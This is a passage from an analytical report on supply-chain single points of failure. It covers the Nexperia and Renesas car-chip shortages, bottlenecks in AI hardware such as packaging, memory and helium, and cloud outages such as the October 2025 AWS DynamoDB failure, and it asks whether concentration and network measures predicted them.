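The factory's weakness was already known. Reuters' *Japanese carmakers assess impact of fire at Renesas chip plant* noted that it had closed for three months after the 2011 earthquake. In response to the earthquake, Toyota had some of its suppliers stockpile chips, and in early 2021 it was coping better than Honda and Nissan, which had already cut production. Toyota didn't make large cuts until late summer. Living through a failure was an expensive way for Toyota to find this weak point, but in this case it was reliable.

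### The Nexperia halt

Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips, which switch currents and protect circuits throughout a car. Hazarika (2025), writing for S&P Global Mobility, put Nexperia's share of the world market for one main group of these car parts at about 5% by revenue, though its share by number of parts is much higher.

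The dispute began in late September 2025. On the 29th, the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by firms on its restricted list, which already included Wingtech. The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions so that its products would stay available to Europe in an emergency. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), the Dutch government blames the chief executive for improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. An Amsterdam court separately suspended him and placed nearly all the shares with a trustee.

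On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The ban came within days of a Dutch order meant to protect Europe's supply, and it cut that supply off. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), published eight days after the ban, still said that regular production could continue.

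China's ban worked because a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had about 70% of Nexperia's capacity for turning wafers into finished parts, including wafers that the company makes in Hamburg and Manchester. A transistor made in Germany for a German car could therefore depend on a Chinese export licence.

In mid-October S&P Global Mobility estimated that most parts suppliers had enough stock to last until the end of the month. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, and had begun adjusting production at other North American plants the day before. CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production* (2025) reports, citing a company memo, that about 110,000 vehicles were affected. So a simple count of the days of stock left gave nearly the right date for the first big stoppage.

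Political decisions ended the emergency. After a trade deal with the United States, China agreed in early November to let exports resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) reports that Honda expected its foreign plants to return to normal between 17 and 21 November and put the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion.

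Nexperia remains split. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese side, cut off from overseas wafers, told DIGITIMES that it needed 330 days to build a domestic supply (*Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026). The Dutch side has found other factories to package its chips. It is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

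Carmakers are short of basic chips again, this time partly because of AI. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, called the company "totally oversubscribed" and said the car industry was suffering "quite heavily". Competitors have moved capacity from basic chips to products for data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Tilger also said investment in the older technologies had lagged for years.

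### Six-cent parts and $26,000 cars

A European-built car contains at least 2,000 simple parts of the kind Nexperia makes, and up to 600 of them may come from Nexperia. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) prices a basic chip at about 6 cents. At that price, 600 would cost $36, or 0.14% of the price of a $26,000 car.

As with gallium, a shortage can cost far more than the missing parts are worth. The two economists calculate the loss from a 5% shock to the $500 billion market for integrated circuits, which feeds into goods worth about $5 trillion. In the long run, once producers have adjusted, the loss is $25 billion, but in the short run it is up to $250 billion, ten times as much. For $36 of parts in a $26,000 car, the short-run loss is over 700 times the long-run loss. These short-run figures are upper limits, and the loss is smaller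 if some buyers have another source.

Carmakers got little protection from being willing to outbid almost anyone for a 6-cent part when $26,000 was at stake. Elliott and Jackson point out that contracts stop prices from adjusting quickly, and many carmakers couldn't bid for chips because they bought electronics from parts makers. Volkswagen, for example, had no direct supply agreements with chipmakers in 2021. In the Nexperia case, carmakers couldn't have bought an export licence at any price.

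### What the rankings would have said

| | Renesas and the 2020–2023 shortage | Nexperia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality beforehand | No known published score | No known published score |
| Market share beforehand | About 30% of car microcontrollers | About 5% of its main car market by revenue |
| Earlier warning | Three-month closure in 2011 | US restrictions on its owner, for other reasons |
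| Output lost | Nearly 8 million vehicles in 2021, from all causes | About 110,000 Honda vehicles affected |
| Duration | Four months for the factory; about three years for the shortage | About three weeks at Honda; 330 days to replace the Chinese unit's wafers |
| What limited the loss | Toyota's stocks; production elsewhere | A few weeks of stock; rival suppliers; a trade deal |

Market concentration would have missed both companies. If Renesas's 30% was the largest share of its market, that market's HHI was between 900 and 2,800, well below the 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory. Nexperia's 5% share adds only 25 points to its market's HHI.

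Centrality probably would not have predicted the shortages much better. Graham and colleagues' list of eight bottlenecks, published after both events, includes neither company. On a complete map, Nexperia would have very many descendants, since S&P found its parts in all of the roughly 100 vehicles it examined. But so would the makers of many other common parts, most of which are easy to replace.

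A simulation would have given mixed results. Under the ESRI rule, a supplier with 5% of its market is easy to replace. A carmaker that buys 30% of its simple chips from Nexperia would lose

$$0.30 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 1.6\%$$

of its output if Nexperia stopped. That is hopelessly wrong for Celaya in early November, when the plant was building nothing. Over a full year it is not so bad: 110,000 vehicles are about 3% of the 3.62 million that Honda had planned to sell. The rule leaves out the weeks a customer needs to switch suppliers, and those weeks were when nearly all the damage happened.

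The low scores for Nexperia are also partly fair. The shortage of its chips halted some factories for a few weeks but came nowhere near stopping most of the world's car production. Nexperia was a single point of failure for particular assembly lines until their owners found other parts, but not for the industry as a whole.

### What a map of products would add

A firm-level map has one arrow from Bosch's Korean subsidiary to Beijing Hyundai. Rolf and colleagues found that the subsidiary offers 101 products, from brakes to door modules, but that its recorded deliveries to Beijing Hyundai are two items of engine electronics. To judge what would happen if the deliveries stopped, an analyst needs to know who else makes those two items.

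Rolf and colleagues simulated failures on a map of about 77,000 firms in the car industry, using two rules for replacing a lost supplier. Under the loose rule, a customer could turn to any firm that shared at least one product with the failed supplier. This gave the typical lost product about 31,000 possible replacements, an unrealistic number. Under the strict rule, the replacement had to offer something similar to the lost product itself, and the number fell to about 830. When a well-connected supplier failed, the damage was four to five times larger under the strict rule than under the loose one. Other reasonable settings gave anything from 1.2 to 18 times, mainly because only 6% of the links had product data and the researchers had to fill in the rest.

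They then checked which scores picked out the 50 most damaging suppliers in the simulation. Counting direct customers found 18 of them, and counting three steps downstream found 20. Adding how easily customers could replace each product raised the number found to 32, but part of that improvement is built in, because the score and the simulation use the same estimate of which products can replace others. Adding betweenness to the customer count didn't help, since a shortage spreads to all of a supplier's customers at once and doesn't follow shortest paths.

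A product map would have helped more with Renesas than with Nexperia. Microcontrollers are hard to swap because engineers design a car's electronics around a particular one, and a product map would have distinguished them from the many chips that Renesas's rivals could supply instead. Nexperia's parts are standard components, and Infineon, Onsemi and others make equivalents, so a map based on product names would have rated them as easy to replace. But Hazarika explains that a carmaker has to requalify and safety-test the control unit after changing even a simple part, which such a map would not show. S&P also doubted that any one supplier could replace Nexperia's whole range, so buyers would have to search separately for diodes, transistors and logic chips.

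To flag Nexperia before the shortage, an analyst would have needed to record where each part is packaged, how long it takes to approve a replacement and how many weeks of stock customers hold. Yole Group's *Nexperia's nationalization sparks unavoidable disruption in the global automotive supply chain* says that every carmaker uses Nexperia components but that some might not even know it, and many of the parts are so small that engineers taking a car apart would normally overlook them.

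## Did the measures predict the shortages in AI hardware?

AI hardware has been in short supply since 2023, mostly because demand for AI chips grew faster than a few production steps could expand, rather than because a supplier failed. In the same years, several supply failures that people had feared did happen: war stopped Ukraine's neon plants, a hurricane closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, earthquakes shook TSMC's factories, and strikes on Qatar cut off about a third of the world's helium supply. These failures seem to have done AI chip makers very little harm. The test used for the car-chip cases compares the scores and warnings before an event with the size of the loss, how long it lasted and how much buffer there was. Here it has to cover both the demand-driven shortages and the supply failures, because a measure that predicts one may be useless for predicting the other.

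### How a shortage starts without a failure

The output of AI chips equals the smallest of three supplies: processors, memory and packaging. Suppose demand and all three supplies start at 100. Over two years, demand doubles to 200, while processors grow to 170, memory to 180 and packaging to 150. Output is then 150, and a quarter of orders go unfilled even though all three supplies have grown. If packaging jumps to 200, output rises only to 170, because processors are now the scarcest part.

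A shortage can move from one step to another, and where it goes next depends on how fast capacity at each step grows compared with demand. Centrality scores, concentration indices and failure simulations don't include growth rates. Concentration matters only indirectly, because when a step has one supplier, how fast that step grows depends on one firm's investment decisions.

### Packaging, short since 2023

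In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on CoWoS packaging rather than on the processors. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand and that he expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. The bank UBS estimated that buyers of Nvidia's H100 processor waited 8 to 11 months in late 2023 and 3 to 4 months by early 2024.

But demand kept growing, and on its July 2026 results call TSMC's management still described packaging capacity as short (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that supply was still tight and that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. By then the shortage had lasted three years, compared with Liu's estimate of a year and a half.

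TSMC also said on the July call that the arrival of rival packagers would help its foundry business. That makes sense if packaging is the scarcest part, since each extra chip a competitor packages lets TSMC sell another processor.

The White House flagged this step in its supply-chain review of June 2021, two years before the shortage. The review covered four product groups, one of which was semiconductor manufacturing and advanced packaging. It focused mainly on how little packaging was done in the United States, so it identified the right step for a different reason. A concentration index would also have identified it. TSMC's 90% share is a 2026 figure, but its share of CoWoS was almost certainly large in 2023 too, because CoWoS is its own process.

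### Memory: from HBM to everything else

SK Hynix announced in May 2024 that it had sold all its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for that year and nearly all for 2025. Official attention followed in December 2024, when the United States singled out HBM for export controls.

By October 2025 the shortage had spread to ordinary memory. SK Hynix's HBM, DRAM (the working memory in computers) and NAND (the storage in phones and drives) were all "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Analysts quoted in The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) said the move to AI chips had reduced capacity for traditional ones.

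The memory shortage is severe because HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard memory, a figure from Kara (2026), *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*. A factory that moves 30 of every 100 wafers to HBM therefore gives up 30 units of ordinary memory to make 10 units of HBM, so phone and laptop makers lose far more memory than AI companies gain.

A year later the shortage was worse. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won, more than four times as much as a year earlier. In October 2025 it had expected its DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in 2026, so most of the increase in revenue must have come from higher prices. Samsung's memory revenue rose by 427%, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026), and the company expected the shortage to deepen in 2027.

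SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Its customers seem to believe this, since long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. However, SK Hynix has an 80% operating margin and so has some interest in customers believing the shortage will last.

Market concentration only partly predicted the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 4,174 is high by antitrust standards but only about half that of packaging. An analyst who examined components from highest to lowest HHI would have reached HBM late.

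### A glass cloth that few lists included

T-glass is a cloth woven from glass that barely expands when heated. It stiffens the substrate, the small circuit board that a packager attaches the finished chip to. AI chips are large and run hot, so a substrate made with ordinary glass cloth could warp and break the connections.

The Japanese firm Nittobo makes about 90% of the world's T-glass. Supplies ran short in 2025, when makers of AI chips and phones competed for T-glass cloth. Nittobo raised its glass-fibre prices by 20% that August, and substrate makers faced longer delivery times. Nittobo's main new capacity is not due until 2027.

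A 90% share gives an HHI of at least 8,100, the same as for packaging, so the index would have clearly flagged T-glass if anyone had calculated it. But an analyst had to know that the market existed, and few people outside the substrate business did. Akimitsu left T-glass out even in July 2026, and a map built from press coverage would probably have missed Nittobo too.

### Helium: a third of world supply gone

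Helium is the best test so far of what happens when AI chipmakers lose a large supplier. Chip factories use the gas to cool wafers, carry other chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Helium has no practical substitute in most of these uses. Qatar, the second-largest producer after the United States, extracts helium from natural gas at one site, Ras Laffan.

Iranian missiles and drones hit Ras Laffan at the start of the Iran war. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the attack to 28 February 2026, while Kara dates it to 2 March. QatarEnergy stopped production and declared force majeure, which released it from its contracts. Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, or 33%. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also trapped about 200 special containers nearby.

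Those containers can't wait indefinitely for the strait to reopen. Helium stays liquid only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and even the best insulation lets in some heat. The liquid slowly boils and the pressure rises until, after about 40 to 60 days, a safety valve opens and releases gas. Kara reported that some shipments lost gas this way because going round Africa added 10 to 14 days to the journey.

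The largest chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium imports from there in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

World production was much less concentrated. The United States produced 43%, Qatar 33%, and Russia and Algeria together about 15%, which gives an HHI by country of about 3,100, below that of HBM. For Taiwan's supply, Qatar's share alone adds over 7,700 to the HHI. An analyst who looked only at world production would have underestimated how exposed Taiwan was.

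The US Geological Survey put helium on its list of critical minerals in 2018 but left it off later lists because domestic supply seemed secure. The Department of Energy added helium to a separate list of critical materials in October 2026, nearly eight months after the strikes. ABC News' *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* (2026) quotes an assistant secretary who said helium "could be a single point of failure".

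### Shutdown or "nothing burger"

Forecasts in March 2026 disagreed widely about how a helium shortage would affect chipmaking. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) warned that the world's chip factories would have to shut if helium supplies dried up. It also reported a calmer assessment from the credit-rating agency Fitch, which expected trouble mainly if the disruption outlasted stocks of about six weeks.

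The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson thought the shortage would be "most likely a nothing burger" for chip sales. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026) compared nine earlier disasters, one of which removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. Over the following year, chip sales were on average slightly above their trend, with prices about 1% higher and the number of chips sold half a percent higher.

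The number of chips sold held up along with revenue, which would be weak evidence alone because a shortage raises prices. Hutcheson admits that the monthly differences could be noise. An industry-wide average could also hide a bad year for one kind of chip. Still, sales did not collapse in any of the nine disasters, and that record was a better guide than the fact that helium has no substitute.

The gloomier view returned in June, when Kara wrote that East Asian factories had almost used up their emergency stocks by late May. She expected strict rationing within 90 days and thought delays in South Korean production were highly likely to limit the number of AI processors. She forecast third-quarter delivery times of more than 52 weeks for lower-priority consumer chips.

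### What Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC lost

By early November 2026, about 30% of world helium supply was still cut off, but none of the three companies appeared to have lost significant output because of it. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of plant closures at any company. But Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

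All three big firms reported record profits for the third quarter. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) put Samsung's operating profit at 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, as it sold more of the newest HBM. SK Hynix made 83.3 trillion won and expected its shipments of the newest HBM to overtake those of the previous generation in the fourth quarter.

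Memory prices rose so much that SK Hynix could have lost a tenth of its output and still reported record revenue, so record profits in memory don't prove that no output was lost. TSMC's figures are probably better evidence, since foundry prices change more slowly. Its revenue was $35.9 billion in the first quarter and $46.7 billion in the third, above the top of its forecast, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. A shutdown of several weeks would have shown up in these figures, though a small loss might not have.

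The results contradict the warnings of general shutdowns. They also count against Kara's expectation of severe cuts at the Korean memory makers, at least through September. Her forecast that the shortage would limit the supply of finished AI processors extends to mid-2027 and could still come true, but it would be hard to confirm because packaging and memory are already limiting that supply.

### Why the factories kept running

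Stocks bought the first two or three months. If a country gets a share $x$ of its helium from the lost supplier and holds stock for $T$ weeks of normal purchases, the stock lasts $T/x$ weeks. Six weeks of stock would last Korean factories

$$\frac{6}{0.647} \approx 9.3 \text{ weeks},$$

and Taiwanese ones a little under seven. That covers the period up to about early May. TSMC itself may have held more, since one Taiwanese researcher put its stock at several months. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it had safety stock and suppliers in several regions and expected no near-term effect on its operations.

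By November the shortage had lasted about 35 weeks, so stocks can't be the whole explanation. Helium from elsewhere must have replaced much of Qatar's. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were importing more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Meanwhile, Russia had imposed temporary export controls in April, and China banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

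Recycling reduced the amount of helium the factories had to buy. Fitch estimated that leading chip factories can recover 80 to 90% of the helium they use. At 85%, a factory needs 15 units of new helium for every 100 it uses.

Chipmakers also had priority over other buyers, and by Kara's estimate they use only about 24% of world production, or 46 million of the 190 million cubic metres. After the loss of Qatar, the world still produced 127 million, so chipmakers could in principle have kept their full supply while supply to everyone else fell by 44%. The total was always large enough for chips, though some of the gas was in the wrong place or not pure enough.

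Helium went to chipmakers partly because they could easily outbid other users. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its domestic helium prices by more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). Fitch put helium at 0.5 to 1% of a chipmaker's production costs, so even a doubling of the price would raise those costs by no more than 1%.

The ESRI rule for replacing suppliers, by contrast, gives a badly wrong answer for helium. Qatar's 63 million cubic metres compare with 127 million from everyone else, so the rule sets the difficulty of replacing Qatar at 63/127, or about 0.5. If helium is an essential input, the predicted loss of output in South Korea is

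$$0.647 \times \frac{63}{127} \approx 32\%,$$

and in Taiwan it is about 44%. For Nexperia, the same rule predicted a loss of 1.6% at a car plant that stopped completely. The rule assumes that replacement supplies are spread evenly among customers and arrive at once. Carmakers had to wait while they approved new parts, whereas chipmakers could use another producer's helium, provided it was pure enough, and were first in the queue for it.

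### Neon, quartz and earthquakes

There had been similar fears about neon four years earlier. The lasers in many older lithography machines need it, and two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's supply for chipmaking. Both stopped work after the Russian invasion in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported having to halt production. Many had found other suppliers or built up stocks after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when neon prices rose by about 600%. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting 40% of its neon from within South Korea. Chipmakers were also lucky that demand fell in the second half of that year.

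Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supplies an estimated 70 to 90% of the very pure quartz used to make the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. Ed Conway's 2023 book *Material World* drew wide attention to this dependence. In late September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene closed the mines of both local producers, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later, and no shortage of wafers followed. A count by firm would have treated the two companies as alternatives, although one storm could stop both. But a two-week closure is a weak test when customers hold more than two weeks of stock, and a year-long closure might have gone very differently.

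TSMC's factories are probably the node in the chain whose failure people fear most, and two strong earthquakes have shaken them since 2024. The first, on 3 April 2024, had a magnitude of 7.2 on Taiwan's scale. TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within 10 hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance. The second, on 21 January 2025, was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but closer to some of the most advanced factories. TSMC scrapped some of the wafers it was making and lost about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.6% of that quarter's revenue.

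Neither earthquake destroyed a factory, so the small losses are evidence of good engineering and practised repair crews. An analyst can infer little from these losses about a blockade or a war, in which nobody could restart the machines within a day.

### Scores and losses compared

Concentration is the only measure with a score for most of these cases. Centrality rankings and failure simulations for AI chips seem to have been published before only the most recent part of the shortages. Graham and colleagues ranked TSMC first in 2026, by which time customers had been waiting for its chip packaging for years.

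Almost all the cases involved a high market share, so market share did little to distinguish the harmful ones. Spruce Pine's share of pure quartz is close to Nittobo's share of T-glass, but only T-glass delayed deliveries. It was more useful to ask whether other suppliers had spare capacity, whether the remaining supply still exceeded what chipmakers needed, and whether the failure outlasted inventories.

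Whether a supplier is a single point of failure can change within a year. Before the boom, Samsung and Micron could probably have replaced part of the lost supply if SK Hynix had stopped production. Now that memory is sold out, a fire at a large HBM factory would leave its customers with as few alternatives as Renesas's customers had after its 2021 fire.

| Case | Largest share beforehand | Earlier warning | Loss | Duration | What limited the loss |
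|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About 90% (TSMC, 2026 figure) | White House review, 2021 | About a fifth of demand unmet in 2023 | 2023 to at least September 2026 | New packaging lines |
| HBM and ordinary memory | About 57% of HBM (SK Hynix, 2026 figure) | Export controls on HBM, 2024, after it had sold out | Sold out a year ahead; revenue up more than fourfold, mostly from prices | HBM from 2024, ordinary memory from 2025; SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 | Long-term contracts for large buyers |
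| T-glass | About 90% (Nittobo) | No prominent list | Longer delivery times; prices up 20% | 2025 to at least 2027 | New capacity due in 2027 |
| Helium, 2026 | 33% of world supply (Qatar); nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports | US list of 2018, later dropped | No known loss at Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC | Still under way in November 2026 | Stocks, recycling, American supply, priority for chipmakers |
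| Neon, 2022 | About half (Ukraine) | Price spike after 2014 | No reported halt at a large chipmaker | Months | Stocks, new suppliers, weak demand |
| Spruce Pine, 2024 | 70 to 90% of very pure quartz | *Material World*, 2023 | No known loss of wafers | About two weeks | Stocks, quick restart |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | 92% of leading-edge logic (Taiwan, 2026 figure) | Widely known | About NT$3 billion at TSMC | Most equipment back within 10 hours | Earthquake-resistant factories |
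| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | As above | Widely known | About NT$5.3 billion at TSMC | Days, apart from the scrapped wafers | Earthquake-resistant factories |

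## Did the measures predict the large cloud outages?

The shortages of chips and helium developed over months, which gave customers time to draw on stocks or find other suppliers. A cloud can stop within a second, and nobody can stockpile computing. Because most outages end within about a day, a substitute helps only customers who set it up beforehand.

The best-documented case is the outage of 19–20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. It began with one empty record and lasted 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

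### One empty record

The record belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Software finds DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. AWS has hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically. A program called the Planner works out which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a program called the Enactor write its plans into the records. Each Enactor runs in a different availability zone, a group of data centres with its own power supply, so updates can continue if a zone fails.

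The trouble started when two of the Enactors, call them A and B, worked on the same records at different speeds:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in place and began to install it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly installed the latest.
3. Enactor A, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote B's plan at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
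4. Enactor B then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that A had just installed, and this emptied the record.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, software in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the record by hand at 2:25 am. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that AWS has not explained why Enactor A was so slow, or why the clean-up could delete a plan that was in use.

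Most of the outage came after AWS had repaired DynamoDB. A program that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. Customers' virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that requests expired before it could finish them, and it had to start again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests, restarted parts of the system, and had all the leases back by 5:28 am.

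New servers then started without working network connections because the system that configures them had its own backlog. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, ran health checks on these servers that alternately passed and failed. The load balancers began removing healthy capacity from service, until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 am. Server launches returned fully to normal at 1:50 pm.

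Drawn as a supply map, the main chain was

$$\boxed{\text{DNS record}} \to \text{DynamoDB} \to \text{server leases} \to \text{new servers} \to \text{load balancers} \to \text{applications}$$

The box marks the single point of failure. AWS had many database machines, servers and load balancers, but only one record held DynamoDB's main address for the region.

The record was empty for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but launches took 14 hours to recover fully. The simple formula that compares time to recover with time to survive would not have predicted this delay, because in it, customers return to normal as soon as their supplier does. A chip factory also needs time to restart after a power cut, but engineers have usually practised that.

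### Why other data centres did not help

An AWS customer who uses three availability zones in Northern Virginia can keep running after a fire in one. But all the zones used the same DNS record to find DynamoDB, so these customers lost access to it in all three. AWS uses a single DNS plan for each region because that makes capacity easier to manage. The spare Enactors also made the accident possible, because a single Enactor could not have overwritten another Enactor's plan.

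Most of this was a failure of the control plane, the part of a cloud that starts, configures and routes services but does not run them. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) warns that such shared systems are often hidden single points of failure, however carefully customers design their own services.

Some customers outside Virginia also had trouble, partly because AWS's other regions relied on Virginia. Until 1:25 am, some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management console for other regions. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, had a defect that made it check certain users' permissions through Virginia, so their queries failed in every region. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but still blocked customers, because an account-checking service returned wrong responses instead of none.

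The other reason is that so many companies have chosen Virginia. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the firm Kentik, told Fortune (2025) that the region handles "orders of magnitude" more data than its nearest neighbour in Ohio. Gergely attributes Virginia's popularity to low prices and plentiful capacity. A team in London that uses Slack may therefore depend on Virginia even if it has never bought anything from AWS.

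A training run that already had its processors was probably fairly safe if it didn't use DynamoDB or need replacement servers. An AI service that adds servers each morning as its users wake up was more exposed, because server launches were failing during the American working day. Perplexity, an AI search engine, went down and blamed AWS.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million and expected only a limited effect on insurers because AWS recovered quickly and might reimburse customers. CyberCube's wide range shows how poorly the cost of an outage is known, even when its timeline is detailed.

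### Bad updates that spread in seconds

Faulty software or data caused most of the other large outages too. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one, which took days. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* quotes a loss of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, at least eight times the AWS estimate. The manual repairs probably explain more of that difference than the length of time the update was available.

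Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a policy update that contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program that checks whether requests are authorised crashed in region after region. On 29 October 2025, as Actuarial Review described, an inadvertent configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic for Microsoft and many of its customers. Three weeks later, an outage hit Cloudflare, a content-delivery network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A configuration file had grown too large and crashed the software that handles its customers' traffic. ChatGPT and Claude both used Cloudflare, so users lost access to them, although the models themselves were presumably still working.

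Cloudflare had another accident in February 2026, when a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

The largest software failure of 2026 hit Microsoft 365 on 12 November. A July update had put a defect in the servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The defect appeared only under heavy load. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had tested the update mainly on weaker ones. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use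 was at its peak. Microsoft's systems could normally have handled all three at once.

Each server that stopped passed its work on to the others. If a fraction $f$ of the servers is out, the load on each remaining one rises to

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its normal level. Maintenance had taken out nearly 14% of capacity, which raises the load by only 16%. At the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the rest would have faced over five times their normal load. Microsoft couldn't simply undo the latest change, because the defect was months old. The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected, apparently as users of Microsoft's office software, and doesn't report that their models failed.

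### Drone strikes in the Gulf

The 2026 Iran war damaged cloud sites in the Gulf. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed close to a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS told customers the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from fire suppression had caused further damage.

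Two of the three availability zones in the Emirates failed together. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans, which spread work over several zones, failed as a result. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

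Many customers recovered far sooner. The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and the news site EnterpriseAM were back within days. EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region and restored missing data from its own computers. Replacing the Emirati data centres was thus much faster than repairing them, at least for companies with copies of their data.

| Outage | Trigger | Duration | Estimated loss | AI services affected |
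|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 78 minutes to withdraw it; days to repair machines | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500) | No major model known |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy update | More than 7 hours | None known | Google's Vertex AI; some OpenAI logins |
| AWS Virginia, October 2025 | Empty DNS record | 14.5 hours | $500–650 million (US companies) | Perplexity |
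| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | About 8 hours | None known | Microsoft Copilot |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | About 3 hours for most traffic; nearly 6 in all | None known | ChatGPT, Claude |
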